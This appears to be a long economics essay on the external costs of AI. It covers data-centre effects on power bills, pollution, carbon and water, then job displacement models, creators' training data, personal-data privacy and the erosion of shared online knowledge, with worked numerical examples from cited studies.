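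The study estimates that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity cut residential rates by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, the average customer's state increased its capacity by 160%, which would have lowered rates by about 6%. The explanation, as in the table, is that new customers share the fixed costs. One weakness of the method is that highways also shaped where factories and suburbs grew, which could affect power prices in ways that the study's controls for population and economic output miss.

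*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual utilities from 2010 to 2024 and found the opposite. After a data centre arrived, average rates rose by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%. The effect was largest among investor-owned utilities, at 5.6% on average. It was smaller where the new demand made fuller use of the grid, which fits the fixed-cost argument.

The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes with and without data centres. Among those that had started with similar electricity bills, it estimated that data centres raised bills by about $0.90 a month, too small an increase to distinguish from zero. The lab warns that utilities often take years to pass costs on. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that electricity prices rose only some time after data centres arrived.

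The two larger studies may both be right, because a state average can fall while the customers of one utility pay more. Neither supports the claim that data centres had sharply raised household bills across the country by 2024. Nationally, average retail prices in 2025 were only 3% above their 2019 level after inflation, according to Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026). But this evidence mostly predates the jump in PJM's capacity prices, which customers began to pay in June 2025. Watten and colleagues caution that supply shortages could reverse their result, and in PJM they probably already have.

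### Air pollution

Power plants that burn coal or gas release fine particles and gases that cause asthma, heart disease and early death. Data centres also keep diesel generators for power cuts, and some run gas turbines on site.

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that air pollution linked to US data centres could impose health costs of more than $20 billion a year by 2030. It calculates the pollution from the data centres' power supply, backup generators and chip manufacturing, then uses a US Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where that pollution drifts and how much illness and death it causes. Each health effect is then given a dollar value. The $20 billion figure is at the upper end of the paper's range, and it depends on how fast data centres grow and how quickly the grid gets cleaner. Most of the dollar value in such estimates comes from early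 deaths, so the figure also depends on the value analysts put on reducing the risk of death.

A separate estimate for Virginia's backup generators found health costs of $220 million to $300 million a year, spread across several states, if the generators emit just 10% of what their permits allow. Actual emissions depend on how many hours the generators run, so better records of running time would greatly narrow this estimate.

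### The carbon cost of a one-gigawatt site

A one-gigawatt site that runs all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites the US Energy Information Administration's average of 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.367 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the site causes about 3.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year.

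In *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) estimated that each additional tonne of CO2 does $185 of damage worldwide, in 2020 dollars. They added up the effects of warming on health, farming, energy use and coastlines over several centuries, and discounted later harm. At $185 a tonne, the site's 3.2 million tonnes a year have an external cost of about $592 million. The total depends heavily on the fuel, since the Energy Information Administration reports emissions of 2.31 pounds of CO2 per kilowatt-hour for coal and 0.96 for gas.

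| Source of the extra power | Carbon dioxide per year | External cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 9.2 million tonnes | $1.7 billion |
| Natural gas | 3.8 million tonnes | $706 million |
| US average | 3.2 million tonnes | $595 million |
| New wind, solar or nuclear | Close to zero in operation | Close to zero |

The damage per tonne of carbon dioxide is as uncertain as the power source. Rennert and colleagues give a range of $44 to $413, which puts the cost at the US average carbon intensity between $142 million and $1.3 billion. None of these totals includes the health damage from other pollutants.

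The relevant row is the one for the power plants that run because the data centre exists, which may not be the plants named in its contracts. If a developer buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, the plant's former customers need power from somewhere else, and a gas plant may supply it. National emissions rise by roughly the amount in the gas row, although the developer's accounts show almost no emissions. If the developer pays for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built, the purchase does avoid emissions, at least in the hours when the farm produces power. Where power plants already buy permits for their emissions, the price of electricity includes part of the carbon cost, so charging the data centre for the full carbon cost would count that part twice.

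Bornstein and Bedi give an upper estimate of 0.34 watt-hours for an ordinary chatbot query. At the average carbon intensity of US electricity, a thousand such queries cause about 2 cents of carbon damage. Long tasks by AI agents use far more electricity, but a carbon charge would still be small compared with the price of many AI services. It would probably affect where developers get their electricity more than how much people use AI.

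### Water and noise

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and the power plants that supply them use water too. Bornstein and Bedi report that the International Energy Agency projects data centres worldwide will consume 1,200 billion litres a year by 2030, more than double the current amount. Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals from US public water supplies rise and stay higher after data centres arrive.

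A global total of water use is a poor measure of the external cost, because taking a litre can lower a neighbour's well in a dry region but may harm nobody in a wet one. When heavy demand drains a shared aquifer, the effect is a technological externality. Water rates raise the same problem as electricity rates. If a town builds a treatment plant for a data centre and charges all its residents, their higher bills pay for real construction.

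Noise from cooling fans and generators is also a technological externality, and E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* lists it among the complaints in that state. No good national estimate of its cost exists. Economists usually infer this cost from the prices of nearby homes, but Alvarez and colleagues found that data centres raise local employment and house prices. A county average could easily mask a loss of value in the homes closest to the fans.

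### Ohio's tariff, Virginia's tax and the 2026 ballots

Faivre and Cen describe a tariff from Ohio's utility commission that addresses the risk that expected demand never arrives. It requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In the earlier example, this rule keeps the charge below its original 5 cents when the site uses only a fifth of its expected power. It also discourages developers from reserving capacity for projects they may never build. But the rule does not prevent a higher charge if the new equipment is expensive. If the equipment cost $500 million a year instead of $300 million, the charge would rise to 5.2 cents even with the data centre at full power.

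In March 2026, the White House issued a Ratepayer Protection Pledge, and seven large technology companies signed it. NetChoice, an industry group, describes it as an assurance that data centres will not raise consumers' bills.

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, is taxing their operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, reports that total collections are capped at $600 million a year. Governor Abigail Spanberger said the measure would keep the industry from driving up families' costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The state kept a sales tax exemption for data centres that was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, more than three times the new tax's annual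 cap.

Virginia's tax is a crude Pigouvian tax. A one-gigawatt site would pay about $96 million a year, roughly a sixth of its carbon cost at the average US emissions rate for electricity. It would pay the same whether its power came from coal or new solar panels, so the tax gives it no reason to choose the cleaner source. The state also refunds any revenue above $600 million. It reaches that cap once data centres use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the consumption of a little over six one-gigawatt sites. Beyond that point, the effective rate falls as the industry grows.

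An earlier proposal in the Virginia Senate targeted air pollution more directly. *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes a fee on diesel generators of $35 to $45 per kilowatt, depending on their capacity and emission standards. The fee would have given operators a reason to buy cleaner generators, but not to run them for fewer hours. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes emissions taxes and water fees among its options for taxing data centres, and these would track the harms more closely than a generator fee.

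On 3 November 2026, local voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

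A local vote suits harms that stay local, such as noise. It also lets residents bargain in the way Coase described, because a company that needs their consent may offer quieter fans or a payment to the town. A vote does little about carbon emissions or wholesale electricity prices. If a town refuses a data centre and the developer builds it in the next county on the same grid, the town avoids the noise but still faces higher power prices.

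### Better utility pricing or limits on AI

NetChoice cites Watten and colleagues' results as evidence that the public has the economics backwards. *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from the free-market research institute AEI, calls data centres "poor scapegoats" for higher bills. Evidence up to 2024 gives these claims some support, but it can't settle what happens when a grid runs short of capacity.

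Other critics accept that data centres can impose costs and want to change how utilities charge for power. Monitoring Analytics would move data centres from PJM's main capacity auction into a separate one, so that a shortage they cause would raise the price they pay. Environmental writers favour a similar approach. Legal Planet's *A Tariff on Data Centers Could Help Them Pay Their Fair Share* (2026) describes a Californian utility's proposal for a special rate for large customers.

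Pricing electricity by what it costs to deliver to each place has a clear advantage over limits on AI. A data centre that streams films strains the grid as much as one that trains a model with the same amount of power, so a rule aimed only at AI would miss the strain from other data centres. It would also ignore location, which strongly affects whether the grid can meet the demand. In Zhou and colleagues' model, adding five gigawatts of demand at Houston without new infrastructure leaves about 35 gigawatt-hours unserved in a season. Adding the same demand at Childress, in a remote part of Texas, leaves 18,700 gigawatt-hours unserved. Location-based prices would steer developers away from Childress without restricting what their computers do.

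Better pricing depends on regulators identifying which costs a data centre caused, and they do not always agree. In September 2026, concerns about who would pay led the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to approve only part of PJM's plan to buy emergency supplies. Investor-owned utilities also earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to accept optimistic forecasts of demand.

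A fair electricity rate doesn't cover pollution either. A one-gigawatt site could pay for all the power lines and gas it uses and still emit 3.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That calls for a charge or limit on emissions, which would apply equally to other emitters, such as steelworks.

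## Job losses as a cost to third parties

When an employer buys an AI service to replace a worker, the worker is a third party to the purchase. The worker's loss comes only through the labour market, so economists normally class it as a pecuniary externality.

Suppose a company pays a worker $60,000 a year and finds an AI service that does the same job for $30,000. The worker moves to a job that pays $45,000. The worker loses $15,000 a year, while the company or its customers gain $30,000, so total income rises by $15,000. A tax that stopped the switch would prevent that gain. The government may still want to help the worker, out of fairness or because nobody sells insurance against a skill losing its value. It could offer wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between the old wage and the new one, and leave the company free to automate.

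This reasoning assumes that the worker finds another job. If nobody hires them, the company gains $30,000 and the worker loses $60,000. In a smoothly working labour market, the worker would offer to stay for a little under $30,000 and the company would accept. When people who would work for less stay unemployed, it is a sign that something else has gone wrong, such as wages that don't fall.

Some economists argue that layoffs caused by AI have costs that employers ignore, even when the labour market works fairly well. These layoffs can reduce other firms' sales, cut government revenue and deprive junior workers of practice.

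### How one firm's layoffs reduce another's sales

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Falk and Tsoukalas model a sector of identical firms in which people do all the work at first. Each firm decides what share of its jobs to hand to AI. Workers spend a fixed share of their pay on the sector's products, while owners, in the basic version, spend none of their profits there. Displaced workers recover part of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Each automated job therefore reduces the sector's sales by

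lost sales = wage × share of pay not recovered × share of pay spent in the sector

The firms produce equal amounts and split total sales evenly, so each bears only a fraction of this loss.

Suppose the firm is one of ten, and the worker on $60,000 spent $50,000 of it on the ten firms' products and finds no other income after being replaced. Replacing the worker saves the firm $30,000 and costs the ten firms $50,000 in sales. The firm's own share of the lost sales is $5,000, so it automates and gains $25,000. The other nine firms lose $45,000, which leaves the ten together $20,000 worse off. If every firm replaces 100 workers, each saves $3 million and loses $5 million in sales. A firm that kept its workers would still lose $4.5 million in sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would save nothing.

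More competition makes this worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A firm with no competitors would bear the full $50,000, so it would keep the worker. The model also allows each job to be harder to automate than the last. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $60,000 for the last. Each firm then automates until automating the next job would cost it more than it would save.

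| Number of firms | Sales a firm loses per job it automates | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | 0% |
| 2 | $25,000 | 8% |
| 10 | $5,000 | 42% |
| 100 | $500 | 49% |

In every row, the firms would together earn the most by automating nothing. AI that produces more than a person widens the gap. Each firm then also hopes to take its rivals' customers, but when all of them automate, no firm gains market share.

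The paper's remedy is a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $45,000 with ten firms. The firm also loses $5,000 of its own sales, so it faces the full $50,000 cost. It would still replace a worker if that saved $60,000, and the ten firms as a group would want it to.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that none of five alternatives to this tax fully corrects the problem. A 50% tax on profits would cut the firm's gain from $25,000 to $12,500, but the firm would still automate. A universal basic income supports sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, so it doesn't change the decision. Retraining and profit-sharing reduce the lost sales without eliminating them. If five of the ten firms made an agreement, they would take account of only half the loss.

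According to the paper's abstract, only an automation tax can correct the problem. Another version, quoted by the political newsletter Unpopular Front, omits the word "only". This weaker claim is safer because a subsidy of $45,000 for each job a firm keeps would have the same effect on its decision as the tax, though at great public expense.

### Whether the spending really disappears

When the firm automates, its owners keep $30,000 of the worker's $60,000, and the AI supplier receives the other $30,000 and spends much of it on chips, electricity and staff. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) made a similar point against a popular essay that predicted an AI-led economic crisis. All output is somebody's income. Owners either spend their income or save it, and their savings finance investments such as data centres.

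Falk and Tsoukalas extend their model to include owners' spending and find that it usually replaces too little of the lost demand. In the ten-firm example, sales would still be $20,000 lower even if owners spent their entire $30,000 saving in the sector. But the model covers only one sector, so it counts money spent elsewhere as lost. Total spending in the economy falls only if people save more and nobody borrows or invests the extra savings.

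Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model that possibility for a whole economy. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while the owners of capital like to accumulate wealth. In the main example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output eventually falls by about 7% because there is too little demand. If it instead sets interest rates to keep everyone employed, output rises to its new potential and workers eventually consume more than before.

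The central bank may find it difficult to keep everyone employed. Doing so can require lower real wages at first, and because employers rarely cut pay in cash terms, real wages have to fall through inflation. Later, the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below zero. Fornaro and Wolf suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to help with both problems, and they stress that they are not predicting a slump. Their results suggest that lost demand is a serious external cost mainly when monetary policy fails to offset it. The model in *The AI Layoff Trap* leaves out this offset because it has no central bank.

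Falling prices also offset some of the harm. In the basic model, AI does the same work people did, so the ten firms have as much to sell as before. If customers spend $50,000 less, firms have to cut prices, and buyers who still have an income get the same goods for less. Much of the firms' loss is therefore a pecuniary transfer to those buyers. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure, which adds up money incomes, understates what consumers gain when AI produces more. They say they have found a distortion in firms' incentives and do not claim that better AI leaves society worse off overall.

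The result depends most on whether displaced workers find new jobs. If the worker in the example recovers half the lost pay, sales fall by $25,000, and the ten firms together gain $5,000 from the switch. With these figures, the firms together lose only if workers recover less than 40% of their pay. If automation moves people into better-paid work, the external effect becomes a benefit and firms automate too little.

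Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely, and cite evidence that people who lost jobs in the past had large and lasting falls in earnings. But a sector's sales depend on what all workers earn, so if cheaper services lead to hiring elsewhere, the new employees' spending can replace what the displaced workers no longer spend. Economic Forces gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines arrived because branches became cheaper to run. However, cash machines took over only a small part of a teller's job, while AI may be able to do the new jobs too.

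Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the distinctive evidence for the layoff trap, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits. Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this pattern would require faster and larger displacement of workers than had occurred when they wrote. They describe their result as a structural vulnerability, which may never become large enough to detect if new jobs appear quickly.

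### The cost to the public budget

Taxpayers also lose money when a worker loses their wages. The US payroll tax that funds Social Security and Medicare takes 15.3% of most wages, half from the employer and half from the worker. On a $60,000 salary, that is $9,180 a year. The government may also lose income tax and have to pay for unemployment benefits or health care. Employers bear a little of this cost, because US states charge higher unemployment insurance taxes to firms whose former workers claim more benefits.

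Payroll tax can also make automation look cheaper than it is. An employer pays $64,590 for a worker with a $60,000 salary, including its half of the tax. If an AI service does the job for $62,000, the firm saves $2,590 by switching, but only because it avoids $4,590 in tax. If the worker then stays unemployed, the economy has used $62,000 of computing to replace work that someone was willing to do for $60,000.

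These losses are partly temporary and partly offset. A worker who moves to a $45,000 job still generates payroll tax, so the annual loss falls from $9,180 to about $2,300. If the company keeps a $30,000 saving as taxable profit, it also pays $6,300 more in tax at the federal rate of 21%. Unemployment benefits are mostly a transfer, because the money taxpayers spend on them is income for the people who receive them.

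Fornaro and Wolf suggest lower labour taxes, which would weaken the tax incentive to automate. However, they note that these taxes are a major source of revenue in most advanced economies, so a government that cut them would have to raise money elsewhere or spend less. Some writers therefore propose taxes on AI use.

### When juniors lose the chance to learn

A junior lawyer who reviews contracts is also learning how to advise clients. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm saves a salary, but the profession may have fewer good senior lawyers in ten years. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues model this effect in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (2026), a University of Chicago working paper.

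In the model, workers' skill grows at a rate proportional to the range of tasks that people still perform. If a full range of tasks raised skill by 2% a year, a worker would be 49% more skilled after 20 years, but only 22% more skilled if half the tasks were automated. Once workers have learned enough, they become managers, who use their skill and AI to create new tasks. AI can therefore slow learning by taking over existing work, or speed it up by helping managers create more work for juniors to learn from.

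Firms ignore their effect on learning because the skills are useful throughout an industry and the workers they train may leave for a rival. An apprentice can sometimes solve this by accepting low pay in return for training. Afrouzi and colleagues assume that this won't work here, because no individual's pay cut is large enough to change what a firm automates, and each worker would rather let others take the cut. Their result depends heavily on this assumption. They note that a competing model by Garicano and Rayo, in which each novice bargains with an expert, has no externality.

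When an economy has a high capacity for learning, the same price of AI can lead to two outcomes. In one, people do many tasks, learn quickly and become skilled managers who create more tasks. In the other, which the economists call a human-capital trap, firms automate most entry-level work, and people become managers early with few skills and create little new work. Cheaper AI speeds up learning in the first case and slows it in the second, possibly to zero. Total output and workers' lifetime earnings are lower in the trap, but profits are about the same, so firms have little reason to leave it.

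Afrouzi and colleagues call this a pecuniary externality because it works partly through the wages that workers expect to earn as managers. It still reduces total output, because workers have no way to pay firms collectively for more practice. Their best policy combines a tax on profits from automating existing tasks with a subsidy, at the same rate, for spending on new ones. A tax on all AI could backfire by making new work more expensive to create. But a tax office would struggle to separate automation from new work when a law firm uses the same AI subscription to review contracts and develop a new service.

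Afrouzi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer skills. Other evidence suggests that AI may pass on some of what experienced staff know. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) describes a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 36% among the least skilled workers. That study measured how well people worked with the assistant, not how much they had learned.

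### Employment evidence up to mid-2026

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a US payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of firms together employing 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, and compared employment across the groups since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

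They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. There is no comparable gap among older workers, and base pay has changed little.

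Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the theory that expensive borrowing caused it. It remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

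Fruits and Stout, who are sceptical of new AI regulation, review several studies that found little effect. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between exposure to AI and US unemployment up to August 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of ChatGPT use in 11 Danish occupations to government records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours up to 2024. Hartley and colleagues found small wage gains in the United States and no statistically significant fall in job openings or employment in exposed occupations. These results are compatible with the ADP findings, because a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties can be hidden in an average over all workers. The Danish data also end before the strongest AI agents were available.

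The 19% gap is a poor measure of any external cost. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and ten of them move from the first group to the second. The gap would be 18%, even though nobody had lost work. Such moves probably do not explain the whole pattern, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by about 2% while employment in every older group grew. But because of them, multiplying the gap by an average salary would not give a valid estimate of the damage done by AI.

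Total employment was still growing, so the external costs from lost sales and lost tax revenue were probably small up to June 2026. The evidence fits the concern about lost learning better, because firms have cut back on hiring the people who most need practice. If that concern is correct, the main cost will appear when the juniors who were not hired would have become senior staff. The payroll data cannot show how large that cost will be or whether firms will find other ways to train people.

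### The "We Must Act Now" statement

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a short public statement about AI's effect on the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organisers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

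The statement says that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It calls for research and for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people.

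The statement's signatories include Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen on the right, a breadth that Axios attributes to its vague wording. The statement doesn't say that AI has already caused mass unemployment or estimate the probability that it will. It also doesn't mention externalities, propose a tax or ask developers to slow down. The signatories' agreement is evidence that many economists take the possibility of rapid change seriously, but not that they would support an automation tax.

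John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, called steering AI "a first priority" and argued that it should complement people. He said the current focus on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, is in effect a plan to push them out of meaningful jobs. The lost-learning model partly supports both views, because it predicts that firms will automate too much entry-level work and that a badly aimed tax could make the problem worse. The Carnegie Endowment recommends better data and trials of wage insurance and applied training. Wage insurance would help displaced workers even if their losses are purely pecuniary, and a trial would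 commit the government to little if few people need it.

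## Creative work, personal data and shared information

Illustrators and translators can lose work to AI like anyone else, but many of them also made some of the material it was trained on. Developers train models on books, pictures and computer code, mostly without asking the people who made them. Developers also use personal information from the web and chatbot conversations, and answers that volunteers wrote for public websites. Most of these people have no part in the sale of the AI service.

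### Training on unpaid work

Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion tokens (words or parts of words), equivalent to a few million books, and that Meta trained the later Llama 3 on 15 trillion. They regard the unpaid use of creative work as an externality even when the training is lawful.

The benefit to the developer fits the definition of an externality, but the licence fee the author doesn't receive is a transfer to the developer. If readers then buy machine-written stories instead of the author's, the author's loss comes through the market and is pecuniary. Society loses if authors respond by not writing some books that would have been worth their cost.

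Suppose a novel takes $40,000 of its author's time and readers would pay $50,000 for it. Competition from AI cuts what readers would pay to $30,000, so the author doesn't write it. If the novel would also be worth $15,000 to developers as training material, its total value is $45,000, which is more than the author's time is worth, so it should be written. A licence that let the author collect the $15,000 would make it worth the author's while. If the novel would be worth only $5,000 to developers, the author's time is better spent on something else.

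A typical novel would probably earn far less than either figure. If a developer spent $1 billion on licences for 15 trillion tokens and divided the money among works by length, a novel of 100,000 tokens would receive about $7. Owners of scarce or frequently updated material, such as news archives, could bargain for much more. Licensing may therefore do more to support new reporting than new fiction.

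### What US courts have decided

The legal dispute is mainly about fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. According to *Training on Trial* (2026), the ruling led to one of the largest settlements in US copyright history. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of each book can train on it without a licence, so authors would gain little beyond an extra sale.

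Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training would often not be fair use. He was concerned that AI could "flood the market" and weaken the incentive to create, according to PYMNTS. Alsup had dismissed that kind of harm, comparing it to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" creates competition. Chhabria's concern is close to the economic question of whether people will create less.

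The first US appeals court to consider AI training and fair use ruled against the AI company in September 2026. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool with material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*), so the ruling's effect on chatbots is uncertain. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) sees a growing consensus that training a general-purpose model is "highly transformative", which favours fair use, but sharp disagreement on other issues.

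One issue is whether authors have lost licence fees. In a brief supporting the plaintiffs suing OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences already exist, so unpaid training harms those markets. The argument is partly circular, because the size of those markets depends on what courts decide. If courts rule that training doesn't require a licence, few developers will pay much for one.

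### Whether people will create less

There is some evidence that AI has reduced creators' earnings. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2023) studied Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. After the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in the most affected writing occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. The study covers only the first months of ChatGPT and measures fees for commissioned work, not royalties. Faivre and Cen say AI may reduce creators' income and weaken their incentive to create, but do not estimate either effect.

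Creative output has not obviously fallen. Zhou and Lee (2024) found that artists on a picture-sharing site produced about 25% more work after they adopted image generators, but the average picture became less novel. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found that essays written with ChatGPT resembled one another more than essays written without it. These results suggest that people who use these tools produce more work with less variety. They provide little evidence about projects that take years and depend on later sales, where lost income would probably matter most.

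Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on AI companies could include credits for those that pay creators. A credit based on the amount paid would favour a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of creators paid would encourage many tiny payments, and neither is certain to produce more good books.

### How one person's data reveal another's

Personal data raise a different problem, because information about one person is often also about someone else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can make personal data too cheap and lead people to share too much.

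Suppose a company wants to predict the health of a sister and brother, Ana and Ben, from their medical records. Full information about either of them is worth $100 to the company. Ana would give up her privacy for $50, but Ben values his at $300. If their records had nothing in common, Ana would sell, Ben would refuse, and the sale would create a gain of $50.

But siblings' records have a lot in common. In the simplest version of the model, if two people's data have correlation ρ, one person's data provide a share ρ² of the information about the other. With a correlation of 0.9, Ana's record reveals 81% of what the company could learn about Ben. If she sells, Ben can protect only the remaining 19%, so he will sell for 0.19 × $300 = $57. Likewise, if Ana expects Ben to sell, she will accept 0.19 × $50 = $9.50.

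| | Neither sells | Only Ana sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays | $0 | $50 | $66.50 |
| Company's gain after paying | $0 | $131 | $133.50 |
| Ana's gain or loss | $0 | $0 | −$40.50 |
| Ben's gain or loss | $0 | −$243 | −$243 |
| Total | $0 | −$112 | −$150 |

The company does best by buying both records. It pays $66.50 for information whose privacy Ana and Ben would together have valued at $350. They could both refuse these offers and be better off, but the model assumes that when more than one outcome is possible, the company gets the one it prefers.

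Ben's willingness to sell for $57 does not show that he cares little about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues use this result to challenge the common argument that people who give away their data must not value it. There is a total loss only if someone values their privacy more than the company values the information. If Ben valued his privacy at $80, sharing would create a total gain of $70, although the company would still get the data cheaply. Competition between companies does not solve the problem, and can make things worse by splitting users between services that work better when everyone uses the same one.

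A similar effect occurs when someone asks a chatbot for advice about a friend's illness and the developer keeps the conversation. Scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites, is a simpler case. In *AI's Tax on Society*, the legal scholar Solove (2026) argues that AI companies scrape personal data in violation of nearly every privacy principle. The companies pay nothing for scraped personal data because they don't ask the people concerned.

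Giving people property rights in their data could force companies to ask permission, but it would not protect Ben, because Ana owns the record that exposes him. A tax set separately for each person could stop the harmful sales, but the government would need to know what each person's data reveal about others. A uniform tax could block useful sharing as well as harmful sales. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary remove whatever the shared data reveal about people who have refused to share. That would be difficult for close relatives, because so much of the useful information is about both of them. They also suggest letting Ben decide whether a company may use other people's data in the services it offers him.

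### Fewer questions on public websites

Programmers answer one another's questions in public on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, and the average quality of posts did not change, which suggests that the lost posts were not only repetitive questions.

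The pattern on Wikipedia seems similar. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that people read and wrote less there on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

A programmer who gets a faster answer from a chatbot is better off, so a fall in visits is not a harm in itself. The external cost comes from answers that nobody posts. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who fixes a rare bug. The fix helps the engineer, but a public write-up mostly helps other people later. Those people lose nothing if their chatbots can solve the same bug, but if the bug is new and the solution stays in a private conversation, each of them has to find it again.

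AI also makes shared knowledge easier to use. A nurse who does not read English can ask a chatbot to translate and explain an English treatment guide. The nurse's gain is consumer surplus, but patients benefit too, and so do the guide's authors if they want more people to follow it. Visitor counts don't measure these gains, because someone who reads a chatbot's summary of a Wikipedia article may never open the page.

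### Could shared knowledge collapse?

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens when AI advice replaces study. A good investment decision needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and personal knowledge, such as when the investor will need the money. People who study investing learn both, and some of the general knowledge they gain becomes available to others. An AI agent that recommends a specific investment gives them less reason to study. They ignore how studying less affects everyone else, so the community learns less.

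Suppose a community has 100 units of shared knowledge. A fifth of it goes out of date each year, and people replace it by adding 20 units. If AI advice halves their learning, they add only 10 units and the stock falls towards 50. In the model, it can fall further because general knowledge makes study more rewarding, so people study even less when there is less of it. If learning responds strongly enough and the AI advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge eventually disappears. Personal advice is then of little use, because people need general knowledge to apply it. Welfare is therefore highest when AI advice is only moderately accurate.

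*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) makes five objections to the model, including that nobody has measured how strongly learning responds to AI, a serious gap because the collapse depends on that response. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension and find that some shared knowledge survives but people still learn too little. The original assumption fits mathematics poorly, since AI models now help prove new theorems. It is more plausible for knowledge that people gain through experience, such as a doctor's discovery of an unexpected side effect.

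In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people cannot pass on what they know. Adding overlapping generations would probably slow a collapse, but it would not prevent one if each generation learned less than the last.

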